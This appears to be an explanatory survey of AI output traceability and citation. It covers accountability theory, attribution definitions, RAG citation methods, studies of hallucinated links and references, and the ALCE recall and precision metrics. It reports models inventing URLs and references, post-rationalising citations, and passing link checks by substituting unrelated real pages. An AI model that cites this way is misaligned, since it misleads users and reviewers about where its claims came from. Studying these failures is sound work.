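# Tracing AI outputs to their sources, and what it guarantees for accountability

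## Traceability, accountability and the kinds of link between an output and a source

Generative AI systems write answers, reports, summaries and tables, and many now attach citations, quotations or page links. Each finished piece of writing is an artifact. Artifact-level traceability is the ability to trace the parts of an artifact back to identified sources, such as a sentence to a specific paragraph or a figure to a specific table.

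Advocates of these links often want more from them than convenience. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026), a paper on AI in the humanities, compares the link from an AI output to a source page with the footnote, and argues that the footnote has lasted five centuries because it made accountability an institution among scholars. But a footnote makes an author accountable because reviewers can check it, challenge the author and damage the author's reputation if it is false. Without the author and the reviewers, it is only a pointer to a page. How much a machine-made pointer can contribute to accountability depends on what accountability requires and on exactly what the pointer connects.

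### Accountability as a relation

In political discussion, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue of an institution. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister is accountable in this sense to parliament, and a public agency to a court or an audit office.

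For Bovens, the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. No penalty actually has to be imposed, and the consequences need not be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions, yet they can be very effective in securing redress. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because an organisation can publish everything without any particular body having to examine it.

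*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, extends the relation to applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots. The first difficulty is identifying the actor, because one company supplies the model, another may build the search and prompts around it, and a third offers the product to customers. A chatbot that explains itself to a customer can even look like the actor giving its account, which obscures where human responsibility lies.

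The chatbot cannot be the accountable party. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2020) argues in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that machines and software are the things people keep records about, while the accountable party must be able to bear responsibility. That party must therefore be a person, or a constructed person such as a company.

### What traceability contributes

Engineers can't work out what to build from the goal of accountability alone. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) offers traceability as the principle that makes the goal workable. In this account, a traceable system comes with records of what it did mechanically and how people constructed it, and someone can connect those records to the system's intended purposes and the decisions behind it. The connection to purpose distinguishes traceability from ordinary logging. For example, a log entry showing that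 a shop's assistant displayed an old policy page is hard to judge by itself. It becomes evidence of a fault once another record shows that the assistant was supposed to use only current pages, and who was responsible for removing the old ones.

In the 2020 chapter, Kroll requires that the records describe what really happened, that nobody can alter them before the review, and that both properties be evident to the overseer and to anyone who relies on the overseer's judgement. Even records that meet these requirements "do little to facilitate accountability" if nobody reads them or acts on them.

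Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996. Investigators traced the loss to a software routine that crashed 37 seconds after launch, when it tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The trace was excellent, yet nobody held any individual or any single part of the development team directly responsible, since programmers, designers, testers and managers had all had a chance to expose the fault but had looked only at their own portions of the project. Kroll does not consider this a plain failure of accountability, because the European Space Agency was responsible as an organisation and its engineering practices changed significantly. But getting from the faulty conversion to that result required an institution with an inquiry board.

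Other writers put more stress on the gap between traceability and accountability. Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, observe that established methods of specifying software make it possible to tell who did an action, but that this is not enough for one party to call another to account. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), on software engineering with AI agents, notes that one ambitious technical definition of traceability includes each element's "reason for existing", but finds no instrument in the records it examined for judging whether that promise has been kept. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list the traceability of requirements and responsibilities among the lessons AI developers have yet to learn from past disasters, but also warn that documentation can become a ritual performed without thought for how it improves safety. These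 points are consistent with the 2021 argument, since traces give a forum material to work with but somebody still has to provide the forum.

### One artifact or the whole system

In this field, "traceability" refers to two things that differ in scale. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the larger one, which is the ability to reconstruct which components, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. *ReqGenX* (2026) works at the scale of a single artifact. The tool rewrites old software requirements documents as separate items, each with an identifier that leads back to the passage, section and document it came from. Its developers say these links let people audit the generated text against its source, but they do not claim a complete traceability system.

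Neither kind can replace the other. A system log may establish which model version was running on a given day and who approved it, without showing which paragraph a particular sentence is based on. A link to the paragraph shows the source but not the model version or who approved it. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a middle form, a record kept for each output of the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings. They rate ordinary logging as mature and this per-output record as still emerging, with no standard format.

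*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades the traceability of a text's production from T0, where no record exists, to T4, where outsiders can independently verify the record. It cautions against treating any grade as a measure of truthfulness, because a traceable process can still produce poor text.

### How sources enter an answer

Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, write the production of an output *y* as a conditional probability:

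P(*y* | *x*, *E*, *M*, *T*, *θ*)

Here *x* is the user's request, *E* is any outside material supplied with it, *M* is the model, *T* is its training data, and *θ* is the set of numerical weights that training produced. Someone who asks where a sentence came from might be asking about any of these. Citations in AI answers mostly refer to *E*.

The usual way to supply *E* is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The operator splits a collection of documents into chunks in advance, often of about 100 words or a few sentences each. When a user asks a question, the system searches for the chunks that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can draw on these chunks when it answers, but also on its parametric memory, meaning whatever it can state from its weights without a source in the prompt. Basic RAG does not force any given sentence to come from the chunks rather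 than the weights.

Checking an answer against its passages requires splitting it into claims, each a single assertion that someone could check. One sentence may contain several claims. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about Barack Obama in 2010 that asserts both that he was the US president and that he had two children. A source might support one of these claims and contain nothing about the other.

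A source supports, or entails, a claim if a reader who accepts the source must accept the claim. This is a looser link than a word-for-word match or a paraphrase, since the claim may follow from the source without appearing in it. It is also less exact than entailment in formal logic, because ordinary language is fuzzy, as Worledge and colleagues acknowledge, and judgements of support are approximate.

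### "According to P, s"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines when a statement is attributable to identified sources (AIS), and several later measures of support build on its definition. The system must provide, along with the statement *s*, a set *P* of parts of a larger collection, such as one paragraph of Wikipedia. A generic hearer must also be willing to affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

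*s* has to make sense on its own before anyone can apply the test. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old Harrison was when it came out, and the chatbot answers "he was 25 years old". Rashkin and colleagues first expand the reply to say what it means in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. They also specify when the statement is read, because whether "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true depends on the date.

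The supporting paragraph in the researchers' example gives Harrison's birth date, 25 February 1943, and a release date of November 1968, but the hearer has to work out his age. So the test allows for inference, and people can disagree about how much. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three named films support a total of 558 minutes for "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the hearer already knows that those films make up the trilogy. The generic hearer is an idealisation. In practice the researchers trained human raters, who differed in background knowledge and strictness, and reached moderate to high agreement.

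The test does not require anyone to decide whether *P* is true. If the encyclopedia had misprinted the birth year as 1940, a chatbot that answered 28 would pass and one that answered 25 would fail. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. This division is sensible for researchers, but it means that an answer can get a perfect AIS score and still be entirely wrong.

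### Sources that agree and sources that shaped the output

The result of the test also does not depend on how the statement was produced. Worledge and colleagues found that two research communities used "attribution" to mean different things, and named each one. Corroborative attribution identifies a source whose content agrees with the output, while contributive attribution identifies a source that influenced the model in producing it.

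Corroboration depends only on the text and the source. If a different model had written the same words, the same documents would corroborate them, including documents that neither model had processed. Contribution, by contrast, is specific to one model. Worledge and colleagues define it by what would have changed if developers had trained the model without the source. The change can be measured by the model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the output, or by content. Under the content measure, source *s* contributed to claim *z* if *y′*, the answer from a model trained without *s*, no longer corroborates *z*.

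Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if removing it from the training data would change the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", which loses the precise figure. It did not contribute if the answer would become "3,475,000 meters", since the content is the same.

The formal definition covers only training data, but an appendix extends the idea to material in the prompt, which is the case that matters for RAG. Testing whether a passage influenced the output then takes much less computation, because the test is to leave the passage out of the prompt and see what the model writes. A source can influence an output without supporting it, and the reverse is also possible. Methods for tracing influence sometimes flag training documents unrelated to an output's subject, and a model can write a claim first and then attach a page that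 happens to fit, which is known as post-rationalisation. A citation is faithful when its source both supports the claim and influenced the model in making it.

### Six questions about a refund

An invented case can hold all of this together. An online shop runs a RAG assistant and permits it to rely on two pages, the Returns Policy and Payments Help. A customer asks about sending back a pair of headphones and receives this answer:

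> You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. The money will reach your account within five working days. Return postage is free.

The 30-day sentence links to the Returns Policy, which allows customers to return any item within 30 days of delivery for a full refund. The five-day sentence links to Payments Help, where the shop promises to issue refunds within five working days of receiving the goods and warns that banks may need another week to credit them. The postage sentence has no link.

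| Question | Answer in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Existence: does the source exist? | Yes. Both links open real pages. |
| Support: does it support the claim? | Yes for the 30-day sentence. No for the five-day sentence, which confuses issuing a refund with its arrival. |
| Containment: does the whole output stay within its sources? | No. Besides the five-day error, neither page mentions postage. |
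| Use: did the source produce the claim? | Apparently not for the 30-day sentence. With the Returns Policy left out of the prompt, the assistant writes the same thing. |
| Truth: is the source right? | Payments Help is. The Returns Policy is out of date: the shop has since cut the period to 14 days. |
| Responsibility: who answers for the result? | The links do not settle it. They lead to pages, not to a person or a company. |

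Suppose the shop does pay for return postage. The postage sentence is then true, but it has no source. A benchmark such as ALCE, which scores how well citations support an answer's statements, would score it below the 30-day sentence, which is false but has an excellent source. The benchmark would be working correctly, because its citation scores measure support.

The page supports the sentence whether or not the model used the Returns Policy, but the difference matters when the shop discovers the mistake and corrects the page. If the 30 days came from the page, the correction should carry through to later answers. If they came from parametric memory, where 30 days may simply be a familiar length for a return period, the assistant may keep stating 30 days and linking to a page that now allows 14. The removal test is not conclusive, because a second passage with the same content could produce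 the same result, but here only Payments Help remains in the prompt, and it does not mention a return period.

Then the customer sends the headphones back on day 20 and the shop refuses the refund. The shop left an old page in the collection, a contractor may have built the search that retrieved it, and a third company supplied the model that added a line about postage. The link is useful evidence because it shows which page the promise appeared to be based on. To get further, the customer needs one of those three to be obliged to explain, and a complaints body or court with the power to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

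## How systems attach sources to an output

The shop's assistant could have got its link to the Returns Policy in several ways. The model might have written the link as it answered, or a second program might have found a matching page afterwards. The customer sees the same link either way, but the method determines what the link guarantees, including whether it must lead to a real page.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Can the model invent the pointer? |
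|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | A question, usually with retrieved passages | Text with citation numbers or web addresses | Yes, unless software restricts it to real sources |
| Citing afterwards | Finished text and documents to search | A source for each sentence, where one turns up | Not if software checks the pointer against the documents |
| Choosing passages first | A question and a set of documents | Selected passages, then text written from them | Not if software checks the selection |
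| Extracting by software | Documents supplied with the question | Text with copied quotations and their positions | No |
| Logging | The system's own activity | A list of the documents it retrieved | No |
| Matching training text | Finished text and the model's training data | Shared strings of words and where they occur | No |

### Citing while writing

In the simplest design, the operator numbers the retrieved passages and asks the model to add the right number after each sentence. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on how probable it is given the text so far. It produces citation numbers the same way, and nothing in the process checks that a cited passage exists. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *C2-Cite* that even models trained to cite sometimes produce markers that match no supplied passage.

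Software can easily catch a citation number that matches no passage, because it has a record of how many passages it supplied. A false web address is harder to catch, since a model can compose one that resembles a site's real addresses but leads nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens. They examined ten commercial systems' answers to DRBench, a set of 100 research queries in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report, and eight were models with ordinary web search. The counts for each system add up to 23,269 links, although the abstract gives 53,090. The researchers also collected 168,021 links from three models answering expert-written questions in 32 fields.

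The researchers' program requested each address. When a page failed to load, the program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, so the link was stale. The researchers classified a link as hallucinated if the archive had no copy from any date.

On DRBench, between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links failed to load, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were hallucinated. The deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the search models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which had the 13.3% rate, raised the agents' combined rate because it supplied almost three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the search models had.

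None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy. This suggests that the models composed addresses instead of copying them from search results, but each model had only about 18 to 35 dead links, and Rao and colleagues could not inspect the systems to confirm it. They regard their rates as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that vanished before anyone archived it would count as invented.

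These systems are no longer current, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, lists two of them as shut down in July 2026. Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer references. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compared models released in 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The successors cited far more, so the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs, even where the proportion of fakes did not. One hypothesis is that developers now reward models for citing sources during training with search tools, and the models keep citing when they don't have those tools.

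Rao and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program called *urlhealth* that checks each link and returns the result to the model, which can then correct its answer. On 435 questions, the share of links that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of links remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. A model can also pass this check by replacing an invented address with a real page about something else.

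Invented references also spread beyond the conversations that produced them, into court filings and now research papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some genuine references never match, so the researchers counted only failures above the pre-ChatGPT rate. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In August of that year, the estimated share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21% on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law papers.

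This method estimates the total number of invented references but cannot identify individual ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, found 3 in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's, with the counts checked by hand. Peer review removes few invented references. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85.3% of them remained.

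### Training a model to cite

Developers can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on answers that already contain good citations. Yu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned this way gave correct answers less often than one trained without the citations. They suggest that the citation markers disrupt writing patterns the model learned earlier and shift its attention from content to symbols.

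Their own method, C2-Cite, tries to give the markers some content. Inside a model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The embedding of an ordinary citation number carries no information about the document it refers to. C2-Cite replaces it with the average of the embeddings of the document's tokens:

*c*ᵢ = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

Here *c*ᵢ is the new embedding for document *i*, and *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the embeddings of its *n* tokens. As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be ordinary text or a citation. For a citation, the system compares the model's current internal state *z* with every document's average and converts the similarities into probabilities:

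*p* = softmax(*Cz*)

*C* is the table of all the averages. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The list covers only the supplied documents, so a citation chosen this way cannot point outside them. Training also encourages the model to draw on the cited document in the words after a citation, though this effect fades with distance.

Yu and colleagues tested C2-Cite on the ALCE benchmark with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it raised the average citation score from 32.8 to 53.2 and average answer correctness from 22.1 to 24.3. But on QAMPARI, where each question has many correct answers, correctness was 13.8 with C2-Cite, 16.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, and 18.6 when the model was only prompted to cite. C2-Cite therefore reduces the loss of correctness from citation training on average but does not eliminate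 it.

### Finding a source afterwards

A separate program can add citations to a finished text, whichever model wrote it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool from IBM. Software splits the answer and the documents into sentences and numbers them all. A second model then lists, for each sentence of the answer, the document sentences that support it. Software checks this list, where it can reject any number that matches no sentence, and turns the numbers back into passages.

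To compare this with citing while writing, the IBM researchers kept the answers of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and changed only the citations. On ALCE, their tool left more statements without full support than Llama did (citation recall of 54.8 against 61.4) but attached fewer irrelevant passages (precision of 65.9 against 58.1). On a benchmark that requires exact passages from long documents, the tool did better on all four English tasks, perhaps because IBM had trained it for this job and gave Llama only one worked example.

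*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches more broadly, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the best method that cited while writing scored 94% for citation correctness but found only 27% of the reference citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% and found 74%. Human raters found hallucinated citations in 37% of responses cited afterwards and 41% of those cited while writing. Both rates are far above those of Rao and colleagues, partly because the averages include models working without retrieval and raters also counted sources outside each dataset's reference collection as hallucinated. Retrieval mattered more than timing. Adding it raised the FEVER score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

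A second pass can also record how a sentence relates to its source. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes labels for quotation, compression (a summary or paraphrase), inference and other relations, such as contradiction. These labels could help a reviewer decide which sentences to check most closely, since a copied sentence needs less scrutiny than an inferred one. Producing them reliably takes a lot of work. GPT-4o drafted the labels for the paper's dataset, but it missed relevant sentences, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours checking and completing its work on 5,199 sentences.

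However accurate it is, this is post-rationalisation, and it provides no evidence that the first model used the source.

### Choosing the passages first

*Attribute First, then Generate*, a method that Yu and colleagues include in their comparison, chooses sources before writing the text rather than after. The system selects content from the documents, plans the sentences and then writes them one at a time, each with an intended source. If software accepts only selections that appear in the documents, the model cannot cite a passage that does not exist.

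The model can still write more than the passage supports, or add something from parametric memory, unless a further check rejects the sentence. The order alone also did not produce good citations in the tests on Llama 3 8B. This method averaged a citation score of 23.6, against 35.3 for prompting the model to cite, and its answers were correct about half as often. A stronger model might follow the plan better.

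### Quotations that software copies

A model that writes out a quotation can get it wrong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EVis+*, measured this in a tool that collects findings and quoted evidence from scientific papers to help geoscientists interpret data. They used a program to search for the closest match to each of the 1,338 quoted passages the tool had produced from eight collections of papers.

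The program found 92.7% of the passages in the literature, counting anything at least 60% similar as a match. Only 24.1% were verbatim, another 41.9% were at least 90% similar, and 26.8% were paraphrases. Of the passages it found, 95.4% were credited to the right publication. All 44 passages from the collection of papers on detecting neurological disorders had a match, but only 76.2% of those from the collection on microalgae did. Even a near-verbatim match could reverse the source's meaning, because deleting "not" from a long sentence leaves it more than 90% similar.

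Having software copy the quotations avoids these errors. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of its Claude models that works this way. The developer supplies documents, and software splits them into sentences unless the developer has divided them into blocks. Claude marks its citations in a standard format that readers never see, and software converts each mark into the cited text and its location. The location is a range of characters in plain text, pages in a PDF, or blocks in a document the developer divided. Because the software extracts the quotation from the document, Anthropic guarantees that the pointer is valid.

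That guarantee covers only the citations that appear, and some may be missing. Anthropic tells developers who extract data this way to check that every value has a citation, because the service does not ensure it. The feature also cannot cite images or scanned pages without extractable text. Claude can read, but not cite, the title and background notes that developers add to a document, so the citations may omit something that shaped the answer.

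### Logging what the system retrieved

The operator's software can record which documents it fetched or placed in the prompt, regardless of what the model later cites. In OpenAI's web search tool, the answer contains inline citations, and a separate "sources" field lists every address the system retrieved, often more than the answer cites. The model does not write this list, so it cannot add an invented page to it.

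Like other system logs, this list does not connect a source to a particular sentence. But it helps expose invented links, because any cited address missing from it did not come from the search. Rao and colleagues propose applying this check during writing, so that a model could cite only pages it had visited.

### Matching words to training text

None of these methods covers what a model learned in training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches for an answer's exact words in the training data. They work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the training data of its OLMo models public. For one of these models the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works in five steps:

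1. It finds every string of words in the answer that also occurs in the training data, keeping the longest possible matches and stopping at the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive strings. To do this it multiplies together the frequencies of a string's tokens in the training data, so that long strings and rare words give low scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring strings, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens.
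3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each string.
4. It merges overlapping strings, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and the answer.

The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The longest match for any part of the answer is therefore next to where that part would fall in the order. In tests, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average.

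The documents come from an index, so no model can invent them. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open a training document that contains those words and judge how reliable it is. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as supporting evidence. The model may have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently. Matching words can also come from any kind of document. In another example, a line in a generated Tolkien-style story matched a piece of fan fiction.

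Exact matching also misses sources when the wording changes. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke the matches into short fragments shared by many files, and the true source no longer ranked first. Pang and colleagues describe an alternative, in which developers plant detectable markers in the data before training. This makes attribution more explicit, but it cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

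### What a valid pointer establishes

A valid pointer shows that the source exists and that someone can open it, though the source may later become unavailable. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were to pages that had once existed, so anyone reviewing an old answer may need a saved copy of the source.

A reader who opens the source still has to compare it with the claim. One person assessing EVis+ noticed a statement that carbon dioxide levels above ten percent reduce algae growth. The cited paper existed and contained the quoted passage, but it reported tests at only the ten percent level.

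## ALCE and the measurement of citation recall and precision

A developer choosing between two systems may have thousands of citations to compare with their sources, far more than the few dozen that one careful reader can check. In 2023 most research on cited answers relied on human raters and commercial search engines, so other groups could not easily repeat it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that uses a program to compare citations with their sources. Researchers still use its definitions of citation recall and citation precision.

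### The task

In the ALCE test, a system receives a question and a large collection of text. It has to find relevant passages and write an answer in which each statement cites the passages that support it. The test uses 1,000 questions from each of three existing datasets.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Collection to search | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual questions with several short answers | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | When did the US break away from England? |
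| QAMPARI | Questions whose answer is a list, with 13 items on average | Wikipedia, 21 million passages | Which films have Gong Li in the cast? |
| ELI5 | How, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Sphere, a filtered copy of part of the web, 899 million passages | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? |

Every passage is 100 words long. Gao and colleagues chose this length because people can check a short passage more easily than a whole web page, and because more passages fit into a prompt. Passage length also affects the scores. A statement is normally a sentence, but in QAMPARI each list item is a statement. A statement can have at most three citations, because additional citations usually did not help.

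ALCE treats every sentence as needing a source. A sentence like "I'm happy to help" doesn't need one, but the researchers saw very few of these in the answers they collected.

### The two citation scores

ALCE compares passages with statements using TRUE, a natural language inference (NLI) model with 11 billion parameters, trained on pairs of texts labelled for whether the first entails the second. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if TRUE classifies the passages *P* as entailing the statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. This is the "According to *P*, *s*" test of Rashkin and colleagues, with TRUE replacing the human hearer.

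Citation recall measures whether statements have full support. For a statement *s* that cites the set of passages *C*:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

The program joins the passages in *C* into one text before checking, so a statement can combine information from several of them. An answer's recall is the average of its statements' recall scores.

Citation precision looks for citations that contribute nothing. A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement alone and the remaining citations still do:

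φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The precision of an answer is the average over its citations. The formula requires a recall of 1 because of how it defines irrelevance. If the passages together fail to support a statement, removing one will not produce full support, so without this condition none would count as irrelevant and all would pass.

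Consider an invented answer about a lighthouse, with letters for the cited passages:

> The lighthouse opened in 1852 (A). Its designer, Thomas Hale, came from Leeds (B, C). The last keeper left in 1987 (D, E). Visitors can climb the tower in summer.

Passage A gives the opening date. B names Hale as the designer and C gives Hale's birthplace, so they support the second sentence only when combined. D gives the year the last keeper left, and E describes the lamp and adds no support.

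| Sentence | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, citing A | 1 | A: 1 |
| 2, citing B and C | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
| 3, citing D and E | 1 | D: 1, E: 0 |
| 4, citing nothing | 0 | None to score |
| Whole answer | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The fourth sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, because it has no citations to average. If the system had cited passage E there, recall would still be 3/4 and precision would fall to 4/6. Leaving C out of the second sentence would lower both scores to 2/4, because B alone does not support the sentence and would no longer count toward precision.

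Later papers often combine the two scores into citation F1, as Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) do in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original lighthouse answer has an F1 score of about 0.77. F1 is convenient for ranking systems, but it doesn't show whether a system leaves sentences unsupported or adds useless citations.

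### Why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness

A system can earn near-perfect citation scores without really answering the question. Gao and colleagues tested two such shortcuts on ASQA. One copied the top search result and cited it as the source, and the other copied only the first two sentences of that result.

| Response | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
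| The top passage, copied whole | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| Its first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Any text entails itself, so the small shortfall from 100 is presumably due to errors by TRUE. On citation scores alone, both shortcuts would beat a system that reads five passages and writes an answer.

The fluency score comes from MAUVE, a statistical comparison between machine-written and human-written text. Gao and colleagues use it mainly as a sanity check, and don't use it for QAMPARI, whose answers are lists. The measure of correctness depends on the dataset. For ASQA, it is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. For QAMPARI, a program compares the response's list with a reference list, and a response with at least five correct items gets full recall, since people often want only a few examples.

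ELI5 has no short answers to look for in a response, so an older OpenAI model extracted three claims from each human-written answer. TRUE then checks how many of these claims the response entails. The researchers inspected 120 of the claims and found that 112 were relevant and faithful to the original answer.

Neither extra score would be enough by itself. The whole passage contains nearly as many of the expected answers as ChatGPT's response, so only its low fluency distinguishes the two. The two-sentence extract is as fluent as ChatGPT's response but contains less than half as many of the expected answers.

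### Scores in 2023 and since

The first results are now history, but they set the baselines that later papers use. These are the ASQA scores:

| System | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4, five passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4, twenty passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, five passages | 41.5 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
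| ChatGPT without passages, cited afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

In the last row, ChatGPT answered from parametric memory, and a search program then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as correct as those written from passages, but only about a quarter of their sentences had support. Recall and precision are equal because every sentence has exactly one citation, which passes or fails both tests together. Gao and colleagues read some of these answers and found many were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage. Larger models didn't help with this method. Huang and colleagues measured a citation F1 of 24.5 for both Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. The low scores reflect crude matching as well as the decision to cite afterwards, since the IBM tool described earlier also cites afterwards and scored much higher on ALCE.

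ELI5 was harder. With five passages, citation recall was 51.1 for ChatGPT and 44.0 for GPT-4, so about half of the statements lacked full support. QAMPARI was harder still, and ChatGPT's recall there was 20.5.

Better search results improved the correctness of answers more than their citations. In one experiment, the researchers used the reference answers to pick the five most useful passages for each question. ChatGPT's correctness on ASQA rose from 40.4 to 48.9, but its citation recall rose only from 73.6 to 74.5. On ELI5, correctness rose from 12.0 to 21.3 and citation recall from 51.1 to 57.8.

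ELI5 is difficult partly because the passages often do not contain an answer. The top five passages cover only 9.6% of the claims in the reference answers, and *CAGE* (2026), a paper on citation training, classes 793 of the 1,000 questions as unanswerable. A system that tries to answer every question will often make claims it cannot support. *CAGE* defines its citation scores differently, so they do not belong in a ranking with the original scores.

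The highest scores on the original measure in recent work come from small models trained for the task. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to draft an answer, label its own citation errors and rewrite the answer. The labels distinguish a passage that does not support the sentence from one that is irrelevant to the question. The model reached a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA and 76.3 on ELI5, compared with 73.1 and 50.5 for the 2023 ChatGPT. Its correctness on ASQA was 43.1, so the better citations did not make the answers less correct.

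This is progress on the benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because the 2023 models received only instructions and two examples. Peng and colleagues avoided one obvious problem by training with a different checker from the one that produced the final scores, though two checkers can still make the same mistakes.

Findings about prompting one model may not hold for another. In 2023, replacing the passages with short summaries raised ChatGPT's correctness on ASQA from 40.4 to 43.3 and lowered its citation recall from 73.6 to 68.9. When Yu and colleagues compared the same two prompts on Llama 3 8B, correctness fell from 38.6 to 23.5 and citation recall rose from 55.9 to 67.2.

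Larger and newer models still make citation errors. *LongEval*, a separate test that includes questions about scientific papers, automatically scores citation faithfulness from 0 to 1. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports 0.417 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 0.528 for Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking. These scores are not comparable with ChatGPT's 2023 results on ALCE, because the task and the scoring differ.

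### Agreement with human raters

Gao and colleagues paid raters to judge a sample of answers from three systems. ALCE's results matched the raters' labels for 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

The averages agreed more closely than these individual judgements because errors in opposite directions cancel. The raters gave ChatGPT's ASQA answers a recall of 74.7, and ALCE's score was 75.3. ALCE is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether a particular citation is good.

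Even the averages become unreliable once a system uses the score to choose its answers. In one variant, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On the ASQA answers that people also rated, this selection raised recall from 74.7 to 79.3 by human judgment. ALCE gave the selected answers a recall of 83.9, and the improvement it measured was nearly twice as large.

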